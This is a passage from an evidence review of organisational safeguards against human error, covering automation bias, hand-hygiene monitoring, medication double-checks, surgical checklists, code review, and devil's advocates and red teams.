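If people neglect checks because nobody will ask about them, they may check more when they expect to justify their decisions. Kathleen Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues tested this with students and commercial pilots in paired experiments on simulated flights, outlined in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*. Students who expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of both kinds. But *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports that holding pilots of computerised aircraft accountable made no significant difference to their performance.

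The pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors. But the researchers found this only when they went back through the results, and the cause may run the other way, with careful pilots being more likely to feel responsible. Professional pilots may also have felt so accountable already that the experiment added little. In either case, an employer cannot count on making people feel more accountable by announcing that they will answer for their work. The Bedford crew skipped the control check despite the threat of dismissal in SK Travel's manual.

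### Monitoring hand washing for three and a half years

All these experiments tested what people do under particular conditions for an hour or a day. A safeguard has to work for years, and its effect may change as people get used to it. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2015) followed 71 units in 42 hospitals for up to three and a half years, using the same badge technology as the study of hospital shifts. The units started individual monitoring at different times, so the researchers could compare units that had started with units that had not, and separate the effect of monitoring from publicity campaigns or general trends in hand washing.

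UCLA Anderson Review reports that dispenser use rose by about 60 per cent, from 28.4 times per bed per day in the weeks before monitoring to 46 when it began. Staff without badges did not change their habits. Use kept rising until the twentieth month, then declined. By the third year it had returned to its level in the first month of monitoring, which was still well above the level before monitoring. The researchers calculated that, at that rate of decline, the benefit would take about ten years to disappear.

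Nine units stopped monitoring individuals' hand washing, but their dispensers kept counting uses. Staats and colleagues were surprised to find that hand washing in those units then fell below its level before monitoring began. A manager who removes a safeguard therefore can't assume that people will be as careful as they were before it was introduced.

Dai suggested that monitoring had "crowded out" the staff's own motives. On this account, people who used to wash their hands because it mattered to them began doing it because they were being recorded, and had neither reason once the recording stopped. Dai acknowledges in Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance* that the data cannot test this. Other explanations are possible, because nobody chose the nine units at random and a hospital that abandons a monitoring system may also have a new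 manager, fewer staff or less interest in hygiene. Staff could also have concluded that hand washing no longer mattered to their employer when the monitoring was removed.

The study is still among the closest available comparisons between a structure and individual vigilance alone, because it covers the same units with and without monitoring. Dispenser use was higher with monitoring than without it for at least three years. The main weakness is that dispenser counts don't measure compliance rates. The data also came from Proventix, which ran the monitoring system, and its customers had chosen to pay for monitoring.

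Some hospitals never get electronic hand hygiene monitoring to work. *Obstacles to the successful introduction of an electronic hand hygiene monitoring system* (Levin, Razon and colleagues, 2019) describes how a teaching hospital fitted its intensive care unit with transmitters and gave staff electronic bracelets, then removed the system after it failed. An average from only the units where the equipment worked will overstate what a hospital can expect when it buys a system.

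### Why patient-safety guidance ranks training as weak

Hospitals that investigate an accident usually have to choose between several remedies. Many use the *action hierarchy*, which the US Department of Veterans Affairs developed and the National Patient Safety Foundation included in its guidance *RCA2* (2015). It sorts remedies by how much they depend on people remembering to do the right thing:

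| Strength | Examples |
|---|---|
| Stronger | Forcing functions, simpler processes, standard equipment |
| Intermediate | Checklists, more staff, fewer distractions, practice in simulators |
| Weaker | Training, warnings, new policies, double checks |

A *forcing function* is a design that blocks an error or halts the work until someone corrects it. For example, a tired nurse cannot connect a gas hose to the wrong supply if the hose fits only the oxygen outlet.

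The ranking comes mainly from engineering experience and reasoning about human error, and few trials have compared its tiers on the same problem. Research on attention supports the lower end of the ranking. People in Skitka's experiment followed the aid even though they knew it could be wrong, and the caregivers in Dai's study knew when to wash their hands. It makes sense that reminding people of what they already know would do little. The experiment that exposed trainees to real failures also fits the hierarchy's distinction between ordinary training and simulator practice.

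The evidence for the top of the ranking is more mixed. In *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert* (2010), Brian Strom and colleagues report a randomised trial of a near-complete block on prescribing a dangerous combination of drugs. Doctors gave up on the order 57 per cent of the time when the computer blocked it, compared with 13.5 per cent under usual practice. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs. The computer could not identify cases in which a doctor had good reason to prescribe the combination.

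A forcing function also works only if someone has built and tested it properly. The throttle interlock on the Gulfstream at Bedford did not stop the crew from attempting a takeoff, yet an organisation that grades its remedies by tier without testing them would have placed it in the top tier of the hierarchy.

The hierarchy is most useful for choosing which remedy to try first once someone has identified an error. It doesn't quantify the difference between tiers, and a forcing function can't block an error its designer never imagined. It ranks double checks low, which is surprising because many hospitals rely on them, but people may put in less effort when they know a second checker will follow.

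### What people notice that rules miss

Individual vigilance is valuable mainly because people can notice problems that no required check covers. NASA's procedures did not require anyone to compare O-ring damage with launch temperature, but Thiokol's engineers raised the danger of cold based on what they had seen on recovered boosters. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, which the software had no way to take into account.

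People remember Petrov because he was right, but there is no count of the officers who overruled a machine and were wrong. The Thiokol engineers were also right, but the launch went ahead. Experts can give warnings that no procedure would have produced, but organisations need some arrangement that makes other people listen to them.

People are also better at routine checking than their failures suggest. In Skitka's comparison, the students without an aid missed only 3 per cent of events, though the conditions suited them. An event came about every 40 seconds, they controlled the simulation themselves, and the session lasted little more than an hour. Even the radiologists, whose targets were rare, found 70 per cent of the planted cancers.

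An organisation also cannot replace vigilance altogether, because people have to run its safeguards. For a time, nobody at TSA noticed that an airport had stopped sending in its scores. Hand-washing monitors kept recording while their effect on behaviour faded, and a manager had to look at the figures and act on them. Staats and colleagues also found that units with higher compliance before monitoring gained more from it than units with lower compliance. If that holds elsewhere, teams with low compliance will benefit least from structural safeguards, even though they seem to need them most.

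Automating routine checks does not necessarily free experts to look for the unexpected. In Skitka's experiment, students with the automated aid tracked the moving target no better than those without it, and they found the work just as hard. An organisation that automates a check to free up attention should measure whether people use that attention for anything else.

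## Requiring a second person to review the work

Organisations require reviews because two people usually miss fewer errors than one. How much a review helps depends on whether the second person catches the errors the first one missed, and on whether either of them takes less care because the other is there.

### What a second check adds

The figures in this example are illustrative. Two reviewers check the same work in turn, and each catches 80 per cent of errors. If the errors that the first one misses are no harder to see than the rest, the second catches 80 per cent of those as well, and only 4 per cent of the original errors get through. In general, the share that gets through is

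(1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*),

where *a* is the share of errors that the first reviewer catches and *b* is the share of the remaining errors that the second one catches.

The value of *b* is usually lower than the second reviewer's detection rate on fresh work, because an error that one person misses tends to be hard for others to spot too. Suppose the work contains 1,000 errors and the first reviewer catches 800. The second reviewer, given all 1,000, might also catch 800, made up of 720 that the first reviewer caught and 80 of the 200 that the first missed. Both reviewers have a detection rate of 80 per cent, but the second catches only 40 per cent of the errors the first missed, so 12 per cent of all the errors get through.

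If the first reviewer also relaxes because a colleague will look afterwards, and catches 70 per cent of errors instead of 80, then 18 per cent get through, only slightly fewer than the 20 per cent that one careful reviewer working alone would miss.

| First reviewer catches | Second catches, of what is left | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | no second review | 20% |
| 80% | 80% | 4% |
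| 80% | 40% | 12% |
| 70% | 40% | 18% |

In the last case the organisation doubles its checking hours to stop two more errors in every 100. If the second reviewer caught fewer than a third of the remaining errors, the pair would do worse than one careful person. To measure this, an organisation has to put the same seeded errors through both reviews and count how many of the first reviewer's misses the second one catches, because testing each reviewer separately would not reveal it.

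### Whether people try less hard in pairs

People can put in less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call *social loafing*. For example, people pull less hard on a rope when others are pulling too. Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, tested whether this happens when people supervise a machine. Her participants handled several tasks at once, including cross-checking an automated process, either alone or with a partner. Those who had a partner and expected only a joint score made fewer cross-checks than people working alone and found 25 per cent fewer of the automation's failures. Even when Cymek counted every failure that either partner found, the pairs did no better than one person.

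Reduced effort may not explain the whole result. If each partner finds 25 per cent fewer failures than a person working alone, and the two miss failures independently, the pair should still find more than a single person would, unless that person would find more than about 89 per cent of them. People working alone may have been close to that level already, partners may have tended to miss the same failures, or the experiment may have been too small to detect the pairs' remaining advantage. Another group of participants worked in pairs but expected individual feedback afterwards. They checked about as much as people working alone, and their pairs did find more failures.

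Skitka compared 48 two-person crews with 48 people working alone on the simulated flights described earlier, in which an automated aid sometimes missed events or gave wrong instructions. Having a second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce. Two people who each missed that many independently would together have missed only about 0.6. But the design gave the second person little chance to help. Co-pilots had to work through 75 multiplication problems while monitoring the screen, and only the pilot could press the buttons. Both also watched the same aid at the same time, so when it failed to announce an event, both could be misled. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions didn't help either.

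In these studies, two people watched a system at the same time. Most required reviews happen in sequence, and Cymek (2024) tested that arrangement with simulated mammograms in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. Participants searched grainy images for a hidden letter E, which appeared in only a tenth of them. The images were blurred until participants moved the mouse over them, so the software could record how much of each image they inspected and for how long.

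In the first experiment, nobody saw a partner's answers. People working alone found 40 per cent of the targets, while first inspectors found 50 per cent and second inspectors 46 per cent. Those differences could be due to chance, but there was no sign of loafing. When Cymek combined the results of first and second inspectors, pairs had found 71 per cent of the targets on average. The pairs also raised about three false alarms over 320 images, compared with 1.6 for people working alone. Participants only believed that they were in a team, and their computers were not connected. The experiment therefore shows that people who know about a second check do not necessarily become careless, but it does not show what happens when colleagues get to know each other's habits.

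In the second experiment, second inspectors saw marks they believed the first inspector had made. Cymek had scripted these marks, which were correct for the first three-quarters of the images and then stopped, with nine targets still to come. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was statistically significant. Second inspectors found 34 per cent of the nine unmarked targets and people working alone found 36 per cent, so seeing the marks did little measurable harm. The pairs found 67 per cent of these targets.

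Loafing was much stronger in two earlier experiments that Cymek describes, in which participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Second checkers who saw the ratings of a very reliable partner checked far less and found fewer defects, while those who saw no ratings did not loaf. Pairs still outperformed individuals in both experiments. Cymek also cites a study of document checking in which people missed more errors after a highly reliable colleague had reviewed the text, but not after an unreliable one. A nurse or an engineer asked for a second check nearly always has other work waiting, so the multitasking experiments are probably the better guide to ordinary workplaces. All these experiments were short, and the 2024 ones had only about 20 people in each group, enough to reveal large differences but not small ones.

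### When more checkers make things worse

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding people to a safety or security task can make it less safe. He was writing about the rush to hire guards for American nuclear facilities after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and he gave three reasons. The first was that an added component can introduce a *common-mode error*, a fault that defeats all the components at once. A second engine lets an aircraft survive the failure of the first, but it might also catch fire and destroy the plane. Similarly, a new guard could be working for the attackers. The second reason was *social shirking*, his term for people doing less because they expect others to do the job. The third was *overcompensation*, in which managers who feel safer take bigger risks.

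In *With safety and security, more can be less*, the psychologist and design writer Don Norman (2004) discussed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed that year, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews of the spacecraft, and Norman suspected that the number of reviewers was part of the reason nobody noticed the mistake. This was a guess, and NASA's investigation also pointed to engineers' decision to skip a test that would have exposed the fault. They may well have been more willing to skip it because so many others were reviewing the spacecraft, but the case does not show that fewer reviewers would have done better.

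How often shirking outweighs the benefit of an extra person depends on how steeply effort falls. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed this by changing one assumption in Sagan's model. Sagan started with a single guard who is 75 per cent effective and assumed that each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn assumed instead that each additional guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. Treating the guards as independent gives these results:

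| Guards | Sagan's assumption | Bunn's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Bunn thought his version more plausible, since many facilities employ large numbers of guards and those in charge evidently don't find them useless. But he stressed that nobody had published data on the real curve. He noted that extra people can make each person more effective, for example by allowing a rule that nobody handles dangerous material alone. Required reviews also depend on having enough people, since a team of two can't have every piece of work reviewed when one of them is on holiday.

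Ghaffarzadegan simulated all three of Sagan's mechanisms in *How a System Backfires*. In his model, infiltration by the enemy made security worse as the number of guards rose, while shirking alone wasted effort without making the system backfire. But he assumed that a guard's effectiveness never falls below 55 per cent of normal, which rules out a collapse like the one in Sagan's model. His assumptions also imply that a small increase in guards can weaken the force. With 20 per cent more guards than necessary, each is only 70 per cent effective, so the force's total strength falls to 84 per cent of its original level. Doubling the number of guards raises it to 110 per cent.

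The risk of sabotage matters less for most required reviews than it does for guards, because a second reader usually cannot do harm that the author could not have done alone. The exception is a reviewer who can alter the work or who gains access to something dangerous in order to check it. Shirking and overcompensation can affect any review. An author who hands over a rough draft because someone else will check it is overcompensating, and that loss is easy to overlook because it occurs before the review begins. On both Sagan's and Bunn's assumptions, the second person still adds something, and most of the trouble comes from adding more people after that. An organisation that still misses errors with two people checking should therefore be wary of adding a third reviewer, and should first find out what the existing two are doing.

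### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have required second checks of medicines for decades, but little evidence shows that the checks prevent errors. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that error rates are lower with double-checking than with single-checking. Most of the studies the review compared had not defined an independent double check or measured how often nurses did one, so they may have counted a glance and a signature as a double check.

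In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2020) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to children in hospital. They called a check *primed*, rather than independent, if the first nurse had given the second information that could influence the result, such as the dose to expect. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses, and nurses did one for about 94 per cent of them. Only 36 checks, or 1 per cent, were fully independent.

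Where the policy required a double check, doses that received a primed check were about as likely to involve an error as doses that only one nurse checked. The odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a primed check, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher. The interval was wide because only 231 doses had gone without a second check. This is weak evidence for a benefit, but it doesn't prove that primed checks are useless. With only 36 cases of independent checking, the researchers could not tell how well that works either.

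Nurses also double-checked 416 doses when the policy didn't require it, and the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower for these doses than for single-checked ones. Nurses may have been more attentive when they had asked for the check themselves. They may also have chosen doses or moments that differed in other ways, so the second check may not have caused the difference.

In Westbrook's study, each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. If checks in the older study had taken as long as those in Westbrook's, preventing each error would have taken about 124 hours. That time could be well spent on a chemotherapy drug that can kill at the wrong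 dose, but it would be hard to justify for a mild painkiller. The older study also questioned whether such a small difference mattered clinically.

### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals and in Ontario

A checklist can turn a private second check into a shared one. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items and requires the team to stop at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Members confirm aloud who the patient is, where the surgeon will cut and whether the patient has had antibiotics. Later, they confirm whether all the sponges and instruments are accounted for.

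Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, tested a surgical checklist at eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients before the checklist with 3,955 after it. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent and major complications from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent. Teams completed all six of the basic safety steps the researchers tracked for 34 per cent of patients before the checklist and 57 per cent after it, so outcomes improved even though teams still missed at least one step for 43 per cent of patients.

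Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each adopted a checklist, covering more than 215,000 operations. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant. The results are compatible with a fall of up to a fifth in the odds of death, but not with anything close to the halving seen in the eight hospitals.

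One explanation is that surgical teams in Ontario filled in the checklist without doing what it required. Hospitals reported using it in nearly every operation, but these figures were self-reported, and a team can tick 19 boxes without stopping to talk. In an accompanying editorial, the surgeon and patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape argued that the checklist probably failed because teams were not really using it. The eight hospitals, by contrast, had volunteered, and each had a local team to introduce the checklist, train staff and report back on results.

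The studies also differed in ways unrelated to how well teams used the list. Haynes and colleagues had no comparison hospitals, so other changes could have contributed to their result. Most of the fall in deaths came from the four lower-income sites, where there was more room to improve. At the four higher-income sites, the death rate fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, which could have been due to chance. Three months may also have been too short for Ontario's teams to learn a new routine.

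A later trial suggests that the checklist can help even in well-equipped hospitals in rich countries. Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced it to surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals in a random order, and complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent. This makes poor use of the checklist a more likely reason for Ontario's result, but that is an inference, because Urbach's team did not watch any operations.

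### Code review before AI tools

Members of software teams review each other's code, and their review systems keep detailed records. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) used these records to study three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. They measured *coverage*, the share of changes to a component that anyone had reviewed, and *participation*, how actively people had reviewed them. Participation was low if authors had approved their own changes, if nobody had discussed a change, or if reviewers had approved one faster than they could plausibly have read it.

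The researchers then counted the defects found in each component after release. Allowing for factors such as size and complexity, they estimated that low coverage was associated with up to two additional defects per component and low participation with up to five. Some components had many defects even though reviewers had approved nearly every change. Similarly, on Westbrook's wards, nearly every required check took place but few were independent.

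The result is less secure than it looks. Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the Qt data, added data from Google Chrome, and found that the apparent influence of code review depended heavily on which other variables were in the model. Models without the review measures predicted defects as well or better. A component's size and past defects were much stronger predictors. Teams also tend to discuss difficult changes for longer, which could hide a real benefit of review. The studies therefore support measuring participation as well as coverage, but not any firm estimate of how many defects a good review prevents.

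### Whether the reviewer sees the first answer

A second nurse's check fails when the first nurse holds up a syringe and asks, "Four millilitres, all right?", because the second nurse can agree without knowing what the doctor ordered. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, recommends that the second nurse start from the original order, work out the details alone and compare the result with the prepared dose. The two should discuss their answers only afterwards.

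Hiding the first answer takes time and can produce more false alarms. Cymek cites a study of mammogram readers in which hiding the first radiologist's findings led to marginally more cancers detected and slightly more false alarms. Hiding the answer is most worthwhile when the second person has other work to do, when the first is usually right, and when an error would be serious. It doesn't protect against a mistake in the information both people start from. If a clerk has recorded a child's weight in pounds as though it were kilograms, two nurses can independently calculate the same dangerous dose unless one of them weighs the child again.

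Code reviewers can't check the work without seeing the author's answer, because the code is the answer. The closest they can come is to read the description of the problem and write down what the change should do and how it might fail, before opening the code.

### What the reviewer records

If a second signature is the only evidence of a check, people will sign whether or not they have checked properly. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes children's wards where two nurses had to sign for each medicine. Primed checking had developed as a practical way to meet that rule, and the researcher judged the process "performative at best". The wards also lacked the time and staff to do it properly.

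A partial check also gets the same signature as a complete one. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff gave an opioid in a simulation with planted hazards, and the typical participant completed one of the seven items in the double check. Nearly half checked the dosage, but fewer than 30 per cent checked any of the other six items.

A better record contains something the reviewer could produce only by doing the work. For example, a second nurse can calculate and enter a dose before the system shows the first nurse's figure, and a code reviewer can list the cases they tried. The record should also include disagreements, even those the two people resolved immediately. If a pair of reviewers has not disagreed once in a thousand items, either the work is extraordinarily good or one of them is not checking. Requiring a written comment on every item works less well because reviewers soon learn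 to type "looks good".

### How much work one review covers

Double-checking 300 doses a day at 6.4 minutes each takes 32 hours, or four eight-hour shifts. A hospital that requires this without providing the staff has in effect decided that many of the checks will be nominal. Before setting a requirement, a manager can multiply the expected number of items by a realistic time per item and compare the total with the hours reviewers have free.

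Large items cause the same problem. A programmer who gets 2,000 lines of code to review at the end of the day may comment on the spelling of a variable name and approve the rest. Jason Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006), based on about 2,500 reviews at Cisco, recommended reviewing no more than 400 lines at a time, because reviewers reported fewer defects per line in larger changes. The exact limit is doubtful, because Cohen's company sold review software and large changes may contain fewer defects per line. A limit is still sensible, and a team can set its own by planting similar errors in small and large changes and comparing how many its reviewers catch. Code written by AI tools has made such a limit much harder to keep.

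When work is split into ten small changes, each may look fine even though the overall design is poor, so someone also has to review the whole.

### Who may stop the work

A review is only advice if the reviewer can't stop the work. This is the case when the author can go ahead without approval. It is also the case, less obviously, when a junior reviewer has the formal power to refuse a senior colleague's work but never uses it. Interview studies that Cymek cites found that people double-checking medicines tended to defer to authority. Reviewers are also unlikely to refuse work if they have to prove that something is wrong, or if everyone will blame them for the missed deadline. They should be able to hold up work they don't understand until the author explains it.

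Organisations need a way to override a refusal. In the trial of the near-complete block on a dangerous drug combination, the block delayed treatment that four patients needed. Norman warns that the most dedicated workers will defeat a safety measure that gets in the way of their job, for example by propping open a locked door with a waste basket. An official override is safer than an unofficial one. Someone other than the author should approve it and give a reason, and someone should review the work afterwards. The organisation should also count overrides, because weekly use means the emergency route has become the normal one, much as NASA's waivers did for the booster joint.

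### Which items are exempt

When everything is checked equally, effort is wasted on items that hardly ever go wrong, and people learn to treat checks as a formality. Nurses in the children's wards saw little point in rechecking a medicine that a patient had been taking for days, and one said, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That is often true, but the patient's kidneys may have deteriorated since Wednesday, or the pharmacy may have supplied a different strength, and both changes are easy to miss when the medicine is familiar.

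Exemptions fail most often when the author decides which items qualify. If changes labelled "minor" need no review, programmers with a deadline will label more of their changes minor. The rule should depend on facts that the author can't easily adjust, such as the drug, the route by which the patient receives it, or the part of the system that a change affects. Authors should still be free to ask for a review of an exempt item, since the optional checks in Westbrook's study were the ones associated with fewer errors.

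The evidence on limiting checks to dangerous items is poor. In a survey of 89 Italian neonatal units, *Medical error in neonatal units* found that units which double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors compared with units that double-checked all drugs. Units that did no double checks did not differ significantly from those that checked everything. If limited checking caused the errors, units with no checks should have reported even more. The units that checked only high-risk drugs may have introduced those checks because they had already had errors with the drugs, or they may have been more willing to report errors.

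An organisation can test its exemptions by sending a random sample of exempt items for full review without telling the author in advance. If reviewers check 300 such items and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors is unlikely to be above 1 per cent, provided the reviewers would have recognised one. If they find a serious error, the organisation should look for other exempt items of the same kind before deciding whether to change the rule.

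## Appointing someone to argue against the decision

To test a plan as a whole, and not just its parts, organisations often appoint someone to argue against it. But everyone knows the critic has to object, whatever the plan's merits, so they may find the objections easy to dismiss.

### Four ways to arrange disagreement

The first devil's advocates worked for the Catholic Church. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions*, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth recounts that in 1587 the Church began having someone argue against each candidate for sainthood, for example by claiming that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. It abolished the traditional post in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to make the case against her. Hitchens was an *authentic dissenter*, someone who argues against the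 majority because they disagree with it. The Church listened to his argument and decided it was irrelevant.

Organisations also commonly use *red teams* and *premortems*. A red team plays the opponent and tries to defeat a plan or break into a system. In a premortem, devised by the psychologist Gary Klein, team members imagine that their plan has already failed, and each writes down why.

| Arrangement | Who disagrees | Whether they believe it | What they can examine |
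|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | One person, on instruction | Not necessarily | Usually the proposal and the case for it |
| Authentic dissenter | Anyone who thinks the plan is wrong | Yes | Whatever their job lets them see |
| Red team | A separate group acting as the opponent | Not necessarily | The plan, and often the system itself |
| Premortem | The whole team | They imagine failure, whatever they expect | What the team already knows |

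Critics can find only the problems that the evidence available to them reveals. Before the Challenger launch, for example, a critic who saw only the managers' list of flights with damage could not have spotted the link between cold and damage.

### The case for an appointed critic

Management researchers have tested appointed critics since 1969, usually by comparing them with the *expert approach*, in which managers receive only a recommendation from staff experts. In *devil's advocacy*, managers also receive a critique of the recommendation. In *dialectical inquiry*, they receive a rival plan based on opposing assumptions.

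Charles Schwenk, a management researcher, published a meta-analysis of the experiments in 1990. In some, people predicted a figure from several indicators, and in others they recommended a strategy for a company. Devil's advocacy produced better results than the expert approach. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) cite Schwenk's review as evidence that artificial dissent improves group decisions, but add that the benefit may come from structuring the discussion rather than from the dissent itself.

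*Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* is typical of the strategy experiments. Participants read about a company and wrote strategies and recommendations for it. Some received expert advice alone, some a devil's advocate's critique and some a dialectical inquiry, either in writing or on videotape. In experiments like this, the critique gives participants extra material to think about as well as a challenge. Such experiments can show that a critique helps, but not whether it matters who makes it or why they do so.

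Later work mostly supports Schwenk's conclusion. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies from the previous 50 years and found that the experiments favoured devil's advocacy, though most of the groups in them were students. The case and field studies involved practising managers and supported dialectical inquiry. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* (Coulthart, 2015), a review of techniques that intelligence analysts use, also found moderate to strong evidence for devil's advocacy.

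But a critique takes time. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate based their plans on better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry, but took longer to finish.

### When the critic is playing a part

Nemeth doubted that a critic who was only playing a part would make people think as hard as one who meant it. She and three graduate students at Berkeley tested this with groups of four, who sat at a table divided by partitions and communicated by computer. Each participant considered a personal injury case and chose one of eight bands of compensation, from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". The researchers had picked a case in which everyone would favour a low sum, and all the participants chose less than $150,000.

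The messages that seemed to come from the other three members were scripted. Two members agreed with the participant. The remaining member also agreed in one condition, sincerely favoured a high sum in a second, and in a third argued for the high sum because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments for the high sum were identical in the last two conditions.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted the thoughts, separated original ones from paraphrases, and noted whether they considered both sides. People who had faced an authentic dissenter generally had the most original thoughts and considered both sides more evenly. Those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting their initial position.

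Nemeth concluded that the devil's advocate had strengthened people's initial views. But she describes a comparison with people who had faced an authentic dissenter, so some of the difference could have arisen because the authentic dissenter reduced one-sided thinking, rather than because the devil's advocate increased it.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether the critic's real opinion mattered. Groups of four discussed a management problem by computer for eight rounds. One member worked for the experimenters and typed the same objections each time, either as an authentic dissenter or as one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with the objections, and one known to agree with them. Participants then suggested as many solutions as they could, and the researchers counted the solutions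 and rated their quality.

Authentic dissent led to more solutions, and more creative ones, than any of the three kinds of role-play, which did not differ significantly from each other. Most surprisingly, the benefit disappeared even when everyone knew that the devil's advocate was sincere. She believed the same things as the authentic dissenter and used the same words, but the experimenter had asked her to play the part. Nemeth suggests that people argue less seriously with a role-player because they cannot change a role-player's mind.

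### When group members already disagree

More thoughts or solutions don't necessarily lead to a better decision, so Schulz-Hardt and colleagues used a task with a correct answer. Groups of three students chose an airline pilot from four candidates, each with ten good or bad attributes. The best candidate had seven good attributes and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student saw only six attributes per candidate, three good and three bad for the best one, and four good and two bad for each of the others. Most students therefore started out preferring the wrong candidate, and could identify the best one only by pooling what they knew.

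The researchers used these initial preferences to form the groups, then analysed the decisions of 135 of them. When all three members preferred the same wrong candidate, 2 of 28 groups (7 per cent) chose correctly. When they preferred different wrong candidates, 12 of 46 groups (26 per cent) chose correctly. When one member of a divided group preferred the right candidate, 26 of 42 groups (62 per cent) did. All 19 groups whose members had received the full information chose correctly.

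The increase in the success rate from 7 to 26 per cent when members disagreed is the best evidence here that disagreement is useful even when every opinion is wrong. The increase is only just statistically significant, and nearly three-quarters of the groups that disagreed still failed. These groups mentioned 71 per cent of the available information and talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 54 per cent and 15 minutes for groups that agreed. In one unanimous group, the members announced the same preference and chose that candidate without discussing any information.

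Training people to avoid biased discussion may not replace disagreement. Klocke (2007), in *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, used exercises to teach groups about their tendency to dwell on information every member already had or to defend first impressions. The training led them to discuss more information but did not improve their decisions. Among groups without training, those whose members disagreed at the start made better decisions.

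Neither Schulz-Hardt's pilot experiment nor Klocke's tested an appointed critic. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, combined real disagreement with a devil's advocate. Groups of three repeatedly divided money between two alternatives, and the researchers observed whether they kept investing in a losing one. Groups were less inclined to do so when their members had different initial preferences and they also used a devil's advocate. Perhaps members who already had doubts felt freer to press them when someone had been given that role. If so, an organisation would gain little by appointing a critic to a unanimous team.

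### How far the findings conflict

Schwenk's and Nemeth's results conflict less than they seem to. An appointed critic could easily be better than no critic and still worse than a sincere one. Most of the experiments Schwenk pooled compared a critique with no critique, and assessed the resulting forecasts or plans. Nemeth compared sincere critics with role-played ones who used the same words, and counted thoughts and solutions.

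The planning experiments and Nemeth's findings conflict over whether role-play backfires. If it generally hardened people's views, groups with a devil's advocate should have made worse plans than groups without one, but they made better plans. The results may differ because people in many of the planning experiments were assessing an expert's proposal, whereas Nemeth's participants were defending opinions they had already stated. A manager can use this difference by bringing in a critic before team members publicly commit to a position.

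### Red teams and premortems

A red team can be harder to dismiss than a devil's advocate because it can demonstrate a weakness, as when a TSA tester carries a gun through a checkpoint. But an organisation can still decline to act on a demonstration. In *Millennium Challenge*, a large American military exercise in 2002, the retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the opposing side and sank 16 US ships in the simulation. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next. They had practical reasons, because thousands of troops were still waiting to take part and the exercise had other aims, but the restart also let the planners continue as though the attack had failed.

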